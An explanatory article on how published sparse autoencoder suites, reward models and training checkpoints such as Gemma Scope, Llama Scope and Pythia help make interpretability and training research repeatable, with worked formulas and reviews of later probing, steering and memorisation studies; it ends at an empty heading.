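# Releasing trained artifacts (sparse autoencoders, reward models, checkpoints) as a remedy for irreproducible AI research

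## What is a trained artifact, and which reproducibility problem is its release meant to solve?

A trained artifact is a file of learned weights (the numbers that a training run adjusts) that its makers publish so others can use it without repeating the run. In AI research, examples include sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret; reward models, which score a model's answers; and checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Groups release these files because training is expensive and easy to get wrong, which makes studies that depend on it hard for outsiders to check.

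A researcher may want to check a paper's claim that an openly available language model has an internal direction that becomes active when a text mentions legal threats, and that suppressing this direction changes the model's answers. She can download the language model, but not the sparse autoencoder that was trained to find the direction, because it was published only as a description, without its weights. To examine the claim, she first has to train her own autoencoder on billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), partly guessing at the settings. If she doesn't find the direction, she can't tell whether the claim is false, her training run went badly, or a sound run produced a different set of directions. With the original autoencoder's weights, she could have started from the direction the paper describes.

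Publishing the weights removes that obstacle. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 autoencoders for the language model Llama-3.1-8B as a suite, meaning a set of artifacts trained to one plan. The paper's stated reason was that other groups would no longer need to train the same autoencoders again.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation vector, and rewrites that vector layer by layer. Single entries of the vector rarely have a clear meaning. Many researchers suspect that each vector is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions out of a very large stock, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for them. Given an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, it computes

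$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a list $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining number by its column of $W_{dec}$ and adds the results to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. A latent is one column together with the number that multiplies it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), the paper on Google DeepMind's SAE release for Gemma 2, uses that word to distinguish the learned directions from the concepts that a language model may use.

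Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ falls as the copy gets closer to the original. The sparsity penalty $S$ grows with the amount of latent activity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty is weighted against the error. In the simplest design, which He and colleagues describe, $S$ is the sum of the activations. Lieberum and colleagues penalise the number of active latents directly and use an activation function called JumpReLU, which zeroes any value below a threshold learned separately for each latent. A third design, TopK, needs no penalty because it keeps only the $K$ largest activations. In every case, the language model's weights stay fixed while the SAE trains.

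Researchers usually judge a trained SAE by three numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation vector, so 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is no better than guessing the average. The rise in language model loss is how much worse the model predicts the next token when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ in the running model. SAEs that score alike on one measure can differ on another. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same unexplained variance at different places inside Gemma 2, yet the loss rose consistently more for SAEs on the residual stream, the main channel between layers, where even a small error affects everything downstream. They also note that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality.

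Even the formulas differ between releases. He and colleagues report "explained variance", but they divide the reconstruction error by the squared length of $x$, while Lieberum and colleagues divide it by the variance of $x$ around its average. Suppose the squared length averages 10, of which the average vector accounts for 6, so the variance is 4. If the error is 1, Lieberum and colleagues' formula gives 25% unexplained variance and He and colleagues' gives 10% for the same SAE. Readers therefore have to convert the published figures before comparing the two suites.

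A transcoder is a close relative of the SAE. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP sublayer, which processes every token's vector separately, and a transcoder learns to predict the output of that sublayer from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|z(x)\|_1,$$

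where $z(x)$ holds the latent activations. The architecture matches that of a simple SAE, and only the target differs. The advantage lies in tracing how one latent influences another in a later layer. That influence is the earlier latent's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector, and the fixed number follows from the weights alone, whatever the input. Recent transcoders are large: *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes one per layer, each with 163,840 latents, and training runs of up to billions of tokens.

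### Reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. It needs a score for every answer the model tries, far more scores than people could supply, so developers train a reward model to do the scoring. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. People can supply these marks, but *RewardBench 2* (2025) also lists language model judges and checks against known correct answers as sources.

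In its common form a reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. As Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the standard approach takes the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ to be a function of the difference in score, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

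$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

(Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, not the activation function of the SAE above.) Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and the training step would change the weights much more.

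Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A raw score from a published reward model therefore has no meaning by itself, and scores from two reward models do not share a zero point. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts. Like OpenAI, they shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. They also read the score only at the token that marks the end of the text. Their reward models' outputs at all other tokens were nearly always negative and had no meaning.

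### Checkpoints and random seeds

A checkpoint is the value of every weight in a model at one step of training. The model that a company or laboratory releases is the last checkpoint of its run, and some groups also publish earlier ones. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained Google's language model BERT 25 times and released all 25 final models. For five of the runs, they also released 28 intermediate checkpoints each, saved every 20,000 steps early on and every 100,000 steps later. All 165 checkpoints together take up about 68 gigabytes, roughly the size of the weights alone.

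A checkpoint's weights are enough for studying the model as it was at that point in training. Continuing the run exactly as it would have gone also requires the internal state of the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and the run's position in the training data. *Pythia* (2023) met part of this need by making it possible to match each checkpoint with the exact text the model had seen so far.

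Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and the same recipe with two seeds gives two different files. When Huang and colleagues trained their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with four seeds, its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points, but its average raw score had a standard deviation of 2.4. Recording the seed does not always make a run repeatable. When Lieberum and colleagues trained many SAEs at once from shared data servers, faster and slower jobs received different batches in different orders. They accepted this for efficiency.

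### What it means to repeat a result

"Reproducing" a study of this kind can mean repeating the analysis on the same published artifact. It can also mean repeating the training, with the same data, code, settings and order of steps, to see whether the finding recurs in a new artifact. A sceptic can also test the claim by another method. For the legal-threat direction, this might be a probe, a simple classifier trained on the language model's activations without using an SAE.

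The standard vocabulary covers these cases unevenly. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question but gather their own data, and generalizability as the extent to which a result holds in other contexts. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, and the badge depends on whose artifacts were used. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) reserves "Results Reproduced" for results that an independent group confirms with the authors' own artifacts, and "Results Replicated" for results confirmed with artifacts the group builds completely independently. Before that revision ACM used the two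 words the other way round, so a badge from early 2020 has the opposite meaning from one awarded that autumn. Publishing the files alone earns a separate badge, "Artifacts Available", according to ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*.

Repeating the analysis counts as reproduction under both the National Academies' and ACM's definitions, but repeating the training fits neither well. A group that reruns the authors' code on the authors' data with a new seed keeps everything the National Academies require to stay the same, yet gets different weights. It therefore cannot reach the near-bitwise agreement that the National Academies often expect of a reproduction. The new artifact also isn't completely independent in ACM's sense, because it was made with the authors' recipe.

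Releasing a trained artifact lets other researchers repeat the analysis, but what it leaves open depends on how general the original claim was. Sellam and colleagues distinguish a claim about an artifact, meaning one particular set of weights, from a claim about the procedure that made it, meaning the architecture, the training data, the method of choosing starting weights and the loss function. Anyone with the file can confirm a claim about an artifact, such as "This BERT file links certain occupations with men." Studying one file can't establish a claim about the procedure, such as "Training BERT in this way produces models that link certain occupations with men." Their 25 models differed only in the random seed, yet ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 on one measure of gender bias. Part of that spread came from a classifier they trained on top of each model, but most came from the seed, and a study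 of any single checkpoint would have missed it.

Most SAE papers are meant to draw conclusions about the language model under study. But a result may hold for one latent in one SAE, for SAEs trained on that language model in general, or for the language model itself. Other researchers can use the published SAE to directly check only the first kind of result.

### Why training is the fragile step

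Reproducing a trained artifact is difficult partly because training can take so much computation. Lieberum and colleagues write that SAEs can be "highly expensive and difficult to train", and their own suite took more than a fifth of the computation that went into GPT-3. Each BERT run in the MultiBERTs set took four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, even though the model is tiny by present standards. Few academic groups would use that much computation just to check somebody else's result.

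Training remains sensitive to settings however much money a team has. In JumpReLU SAEs, a setting called the bandwidth controls how the training code estimates the gradients of the thresholds. Lieberum and colleagues report that a large value gives SAEs that are sparse but copy the activations poorly, while with a small value the thresholds fail to train, so the SAE is not sparse. They found a workable value, 0.001, by trying many across several layers. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 such details for RLHF. For example, if the code uses the same token to pad texts to equal length and to mark the end of a text, the model often fails to learn when to stop writing. In two of their runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the reward rose as intended while the summaries degenerated into strings of words without spaces.

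These sensitivities make it hard to find the cause when two groups get different results. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on small models, but Lieberum and colleagues found that on Gemma 2, transcoders damaged the language model's predictions more than SAEs did at the same L0. They suggest several possible reasons, including the newer model architecture, a different activation function, other training details, and mistakes in one of the two implementations.

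Missing data can make it impossible to repeat a training run exactly. Google's original training set for BERT is unavailable, so Sellam et al. used a later collection gathered by the same method, but they could not match the original model on every test at once. After one million steps, the number in the original paper, their models equalled it on a question-answering test but did worse on a set of language-understanding tests. After two million steps, they matched it on language understanding and surpassed it on question answering. He et al. list the text used to train the Gemma Scope SAEs as proprietary. A laboratory that cannot or will not publish its training data can still publish the weights.

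A rerun depends partly on tacit knowledge, which practitioners use but have not written down or cannot fully write down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied it among laboratory scientists. Huang and colleagues repeatedly needed details that had not been written down. OpenAI's paper reported a million training episodes from a dataset of 116,722 posts, so they had to guess that the run had cycled through the posts repeatedly, reshuffling each time. They used the released OpenAI checkpoint to guess another missing step. Its summaries always stopped in under 48 tokens, so they suspected that the original training had given a fixed score of −1 to any summary that failed to end.

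## What do published SAE suites spare their users, and what research followed?

Training an SAE requires settling dozens of details before anyone can examine its latents. Google DeepMind did this for its open language model Gemma 2 and released the resulting SAEs in 2024 as the Gemma Scope suite, so users can download them instead of repeating the work.

### The making of Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues ran Gemma 2 on the kind of text used to pretrain Gemma 1 and recorded activation vectors at three sites in every layer: the joint output of the attention heads (which move information between tokens), the output of the MLP sublayer, and the residual stream after the MLP. They stored the vectors on disk so that they could retrain SAEs with new settings without recomputing them.

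Vectors from the same document resemble each other, so training an SAE on them in order would mean using batches with little variety. The team therefore shuffled the vectors in groups of about a million. It guessed that a perfect shuffle would make little difference, but did not check this systematically.

Next, the team divided the vectors by a constant $C$ so that their squared length averaged 1. Raw lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, and the division made settings that worked in one place more likely to work in another. The team then trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. For each site and width (the number of latents), they repeated the run with several sparsity coefficients, so users can choose between SAEs with few active latents and SAEs that reproduce the activations more faithfully.

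The bandwidth is $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and a value that is too small or too large can spoil a run. For almost every token, moving a latent's threshold $\theta$ very slightly changes nothing, so the exact gradient is zero and ordinary training would never adjust the threshold. The training code instead estimates the gradient from inputs close to $\theta$, and $\varepsilon$ sets how close they must be. With a small $\varepsilon$, hardly any inputs count and the estimate is very noisy, while a large $\varepsilon$ makes it steadier but biased. The right value also depends on how the vectors are normalised. If they were a hundred times longer, 0.001 would cover a window a hundred times narrower relative to their length, so a group that copied the number but not the scaling could easily end up with thresholds that never move.

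The last step was to hide the normalisation from the user. For a raw activation vector $x$, the SAE in training computes

$$f = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}\big(W_{enc}(x/C - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = C\,(W_{dec} f + b_{dec}).$$

Multiplying a JumpReLU's input and its threshold by $C$ multiplies its output by $C$. The team could therefore define

$$b'_{enc} = C\,b_{enc} - C\,W_{enc} b_{dec}, \qquad b'_{dec} = C\,b_{dec}, \qquad \theta' = C\,\theta$$

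and publish an SAE that accepts $x$ as it comes out of the language model:

$$f' = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta'}(W_{enc}\,x + b'_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec} f' + b'_{dec}.$$

Users don't need to know $C$ to use the published version. If $C$ is 50, the training threshold of 0.02 has already been rescaled to 1.0, and a latent activation of 0.1 during training becomes 5.

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and the 9B model has 42, so two widths at each of three sites per layer makes 408 SAEs. The main release of more than 400 also includes some extra widths and SAEs for a few layers of the 27B model. Counting each sparsity level separately, the team published over 2,000 SAEs.

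The team also published its evaluations, which used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Judged by the rise in language model loss, SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the chat version as SAEs trained on the chat version. Of the types of text tested, the loss rose most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues suspected this was because the SAEs had trained mostly on English.

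### Later suites

Llama Scope, by He and colleagues, followed within months. The suite has 256 artifacts, covering all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B at four positions and two widths. A quarter of them, those at one of the four positions, are transcoders rather than SAEs. The group trained them all on SlimPajama, a public text collection, using TopK, under which a latent can be silent on a token just because $K$ others were stronger. After training, the group replaced the TopK rule with a threshold, set so that $K$ latents are active on average. This turned the artifacts into JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent switches on or off independently of the others.

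In January 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire released SAEs for a larger model, but with much narrower coverage. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes one SAE for a single layer of each model. Users can find and steer latents at that layer, but they can't use these SAEs to follow a computation from layer to layer.

Google DeepMind designed its second suite, from December 2025, with such tracing in mind. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, in base and chat versions. For the chat versions, the team trained the base SAEs further on answers that the chat models had written. They also changed the sparsity penalty so that it grows with the squared distance from a target L0, which lets the trainer set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for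 a coefficient that produces it. A further penalty on latents that are active too often could eliminate those active on more than 10% of tokens.

The suite also includes crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers. Training a separate SAE for each layer may split a concept that the language model spreads over several layers. Each latent in the Gemma Scope 2 crosscoders reads from one of four chosen layers and helps reconstruct that layer and the later ones.

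Two suites from 2026 cover Alibaba's Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the Qwen team, describes 14 groups of TopK SAEs for seven models, all trained on the residual stream with in-house data. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. They used public text and covered three sites in each of the two smaller models. They published the paper in June 2026 and promised the SAE files for "the coming months".

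| Suite | Described by | Language models | Sites | Widths | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers; 27B, three layers | Attention, MLP, residual stream; transcoders for 2B | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, all layers | Attention, MLP, residual stream, transcoders | 32K, 128K | TopK, converted to JumpReLU |
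| Goodfire SAEs | Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19; Llama 3.3 70B, layer 50 | One layer per model | Not stated | Based on an Anthropic ReLU design |
| Gemma Scope 2 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 from 270M to 27B, base and chat, all layers | Attention, MLP, residual stream, transcoders; crosscoders over four layers | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, all layers | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | TopK |
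| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, all layers; 8B, layers 0 to 8; all chat | Attention, MLP, residual stream; residual stream only for 8B | 16K, 65K (for 1.7B) | JumpReLU |

Gemma Scope also saved work for people training their own SAEs. McDougall et al. and He, Wang et al. used the same bandwidth, 0.001.

### Probing

If SAE latents match the concepts a language model uses, a probe (a simple classifier) built on a few latents should do well, especially when training data is scarce or noisy. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma Scope for the main results and repeated the core ones with Llama Scope.

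For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. They simulated a practitioner who picks one method per task on validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test results, because comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on the test data would have favoured whichever side had more attempts.

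With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes brought no meaningful gain when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half of the labels. When the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. One latent identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing), but scored 0.64 on French translations of the same prompts. The cause may be the mostly English training text, which Lieberum and colleagues also blamed for the Europarl result.

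Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary probes when using activations from all tokens of a text instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all tokens, the share of tasks on which SAE probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use all the tokens, which showed that much of the apparent advantage had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

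One latent that responds to ungrammatical text led the researchers to labelling errors in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. A panel of three language models disagreed with 25% of CoLA's labels. Logistic regression also revealed this kind of error, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, to push its answer towards some concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other steering methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They drew 500 concepts for each tested layer from Neuronpedia, a website that displays SAE latents with descriptions written by a language model. For every concept, they generated 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. A language model judge gave each steered answer three ratings from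 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

They also scored how well each method detects a concept in a text and averaged the scores over four layers, with 1 being perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: asking for the concept in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
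| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means: average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its Neuronpedia description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows use the same weights. Choosing the latent from labelled examples instead of its description removed most of the gap in detection, so many of the detection failures came from the descriptions rather than the SAE. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions tend to capture individual words and miss abstract concepts. But better selection didn't improve steering, and subtracting one average from another, which needs no SAE, still did better.

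In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited the question with the same published weights but new labels. They ran Stack Exchange posts through Gemma 2 and matched latents with users' tags for the posts, such as "baseball". After dropping rare tags and latents with little predicted effect on the output, they kept the 50 best pairs and tuned the steering strength for each latent. The SAEs then scored close to LoRA on AxBench but still below prompting.

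Their result shows that the suite contains latents that steer well, and that the descriptions used in AxBench often fail to identify them. It doesn't show that an SAE has a good latent for every concept a user may want, because they selected pairs that looked promising, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from a list. Their experiment also gives an idea of what the download saved. For most forums, it ran within a day on a single server with H100 chips, and for some it fit on a consumer graphics card.

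Makers of SAE suites have tended to demonstrate them with easier comparisons. He, Wang and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with a latent linked to refusals. On XSTest, a set of prompts for measuring excessive refusal, the model's refusal rate rose from 69% to 95% for unsafe requests and from 3% to 52% for safe ones. They compared steering with this latent to no steering and to steering with a random latent, but not to a prompt that tells the model to refuse.

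### Tracing circuits

Transcoders have a different use, which is tracing circuits. A circuit is a set of latents in different layers, together with the influences between them, that produces a particular output. With the attention patterns held fixed, a program can use transcoders to calculate every influence on the next token and drop the latents that hardly matter, which produces an attribution graph.

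Anthropic researchers had found in the company's own models that graphs become sparser with cross-layer transcoders, in which one latent can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. McDougall and colleagues trained both cross-layer and single-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 and generally found the same. On the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the 1B chat model has to continue an acronym, a given number of cross-layer latents accounted for more of the total influence than the same number of single-layer ones. Because the weights are public, others can repeat the analysis.

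A compact graph is still a hypothesis about how the model works. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that attribution helps select candidate connections, which researchers then have to test by intervening. Even a successful intervention may not show how the model normally arrives at its answer. In one case they discuss, an edit changed the answer through a route that had been inactive before the edit.

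### Negative results and Google DeepMind's change of priority

Wu and colleagues used Gemma Scope, which they considered the best set of SAEs available for Gemma models. If they had trained their own SAEs and those had performed poorly, a defender could have blamed the training. Kantamneni and colleagues could try the suite's range of widths and sparsities, choose the strongest candidates, and then check the result on a second suite from another laboratory. They could not settle their disagreement with an earlier Anthropic result in the same way, because they had no access to the dataset behind it. At the time, they knew of only two other papers that reported SAEs failing to help on a practical task.

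Two of the critics, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked on both Gemma Scope and the probing study. Publishing the weights also influenced which models the critics examined. Wu and colleagues chose Gemma 2 partly because SAEs for it already existed, and they stopped at the 9B model because nobody had published descriptions of the SAE latents for the 27B model.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" but hoped the new suite would be useful to others. The probing results, which two team members had co-written, are probably part of the reason. In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues wrote that they had become less excited about inventing new SAE architectures but were still interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in practical uses such as debugging strange model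 behaviour. They also wanted SAEs measured against simple baselines.

Releasing a second suite is consistent with that view, since a team can doubt that a better SAE design is the most valuable thing to work on and still want existing designs on a newer model. McDougall and colleagues write that research based on the first suite encouraged them. They could also adapt the first suite's code and keep most of its training procedure, which presumably made the decision easier.

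SAEs face their strongest competition when the concept is already known, because anyone with labelled examples of it can train a probe directly. SAEs are more attractive when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable set of latents can support this kind of exploration even if it performs worse on predefined tasks. Neither the probing study nor AxBench mainly tested that use.

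### SAEs against random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic challenge in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They asked whether the usual scores can distinguish a properly trained SAE from one that had little chance to learn its directions.

They began with artificial data whose true directions they knew. Each 100-number vector was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. Some directions occurred far more often than others, as concepts probably do in real text. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. All four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but JumpReLU and two others found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK found 43%. An SAE can therefore score well on reconstruction and still miss most of the directions it is meant to find.

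For real activations, whose true directions are unknown, they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B alongside versions with restricted training. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder fixed. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts.

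The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, because its limit leaves room for a good deal of learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to the starting one. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn.

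Results were more mixed when the decoder was completely fixed. With JumpReLU at an L0 of 160, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. With BatchTopK, another SAE design, the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, but at one sparsity level the probing score matched the fully trained SAE's 0.70. The probing benchmark looks like the weakest of these measures. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance. They present their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

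Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly treat the test as a control for claims about what latents mean, alongside experiments in which SAEs trained on a language model with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those for a trained one. In their view, recovering the true directions, describing a latent correctly, explaining how the model computes something, and being useful for a task are separate achievements that need separate evidence. A high interpretability score does not establish the other three, and a latent may work well for steering even if the SAE fails to recover every direction.

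Korznikov and colleagues did not test the published suites. They trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens, a sixteenth of what Gemma Scope's SAEs of similar width received, so the gap between real and handicapped SAEs might be larger for Gemma Scope. Users can't check this with the downloaded suite alone, because they would also need to train a handicapped version with the same recipe on the same text. Google has not published that text, though Llama Scope's training text is public. Each SAE in the study took about 12 hours to train on one A100 chip, but matching a full suite's training would take longer.

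## What do published training checkpoints such as Pythia's make it possible to repeat?

Pythia, which the open research group EleutherAI released in 2023, covers whole training runs, whereas most SAE suites are made for finished language models. Researchers can download each Pythia model at 154 points in training, from its random starting weights to its last step, and look up the text it had processed by each point.

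### Pythia's design

EleutherAI trained models of eight sizes: 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B parameters. It trained each size twice, once on the Pile, its own collection of English text from 22 sources, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Within each set, all eight models were meant to process the same text in the same order.

Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and each run lasted 143,000 steps:

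$$1{,}024 \times 2{,}048 = 2{,}097{,}152 \text{ tokens per step}$$

$$143{,}000 \times 2{,}097{,}152 = 299{,}892{,}736{,}000 \text{ tokens in all}$$

The team chose this total, about 300 billion tokens, to match GPT-3 and Meta's OPT models. The full Pile has 334 billion tokens, so the first set of models did not complete one pass through it. The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion, so the second set began another pass around step 99,000.

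Each Pythia model has 154 published checkpoints, taken at step 0, at ten steps that double from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000.

The Pythia team prioritized consistency across model sizes over performance. Small models usually train on small batches, but *Pythia* reports using four to eight times the standard batch size for models under a billion parameters, so that models of every size would have trained on the same text by step 10,000. The small models still trained without trouble, and the suite scored about as well as OPT models of equal size.

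### Finding the step and restarting the run

Pythia's checkpoints let a researcher test when a model became able to recite a passage, while the final weights alone only allow a test of whether it can. Pythia's training data has a fixed order, so each sequence can be matched to a training step. At 1,024 sequences per step, the 50-millionth sequence falls in step 48,829. A researcher can test recall before the model trained on that sequence, using the checkpoint from step 48,000, and afterward, using the one from step 49,000. Because the passage may also occur elsewhere in the Pile, the deduplicated models are the better choice for this test.

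Researchers can also restart a run from a late checkpoint, change the remaining training text, and compare the result with the original final model. The two models share most of their training and differ in one known respect. Restarting also takes much less compute than a new run. The 6.9B model took 33,500 GPU-hours to train, so repeating its last 7% takes about 2,300.

Restarting training from a checkpoint requires its optimizer states, which are large files. According to the project's instructions, as copied in March 2025 by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, researchers could download these states only for the final step and had to email for the others. The unsigned notes *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* report that many intermediate optimizer files are now online, but that nobody has yet shown that a run resumed from them matches the original.

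### Changing the pronouns

EleutherAI used this kind of restart to study gender bias. The team resumed training the deduplicated models with 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters from 21 billion tokens before the end (roughly step 133,000), replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining training text. For the 1.4B model, they also tried making this change over the last 63 billion tokens.

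They measured the effect with two tests. In their version of WinoBias, the model reads a sentence with two occupations and chooses "him" or "her" for one of them. The score is the share of answers that fit the stereotype, with 0.5 as chance. The score fell at every model size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite ones. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped version, bias also fell, but the scores fluctuated so much during training that the team could not tell whether the models or the test were unstable. Performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, barely declined.

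A general shift towards "her" could be a simpler explanation for much of the fall in the WinoBias score. If "her" is the stereotyped answer in half the items, a model that always answers "her" scores 0.5 and looks unbiased. On such a balanced test, though, this shift would not explain why the 6.9B model's score fell below 0.5.

### Memorisation and the order of the data

Several members of the team expected models to memorise text seen late in training more often than text seen early. To test this, they prompted models with the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. If order made no difference, memorised sequences would be scattered evenly through the run, and the number per batch would follow a Poisson distribution. The 12B models' counts fit this distribution very well, and the team concluded that order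 has little effect on memorisation.

This means developers can't protect sensitive text by placing it early in training. The team still recommended placing it there so that developers could test a partly trained model and notice the problem before the run ended.

Two years later, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used the published order to look for a subtler effect than exact recitation. They measured the probability a model gave to each training sequence and used a second model, not trained in that order, to correct for some texts being easier to predict than others. They then correlated the result with the sequence's place in the run.

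Later sequences did get higher probabilities. The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, small but detectable with up to a million sequences. As a control, they tested the 6.9B model trained on the standard Pile against the order used for its deduplicated counterpart, and found almost no correlation. A trend this small could easily fail to show up in counts of exact recitations, so this result is compatible with the earlier one.

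A developer who knows the order of her training data can use this trend to test whether somebody else's model descends from hers. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another open model family. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing such a correlation with the training order in an unrelated model was at most about one in a hundred million. They could run the test from outside EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, because the order is public.

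### Frequent and rare terms

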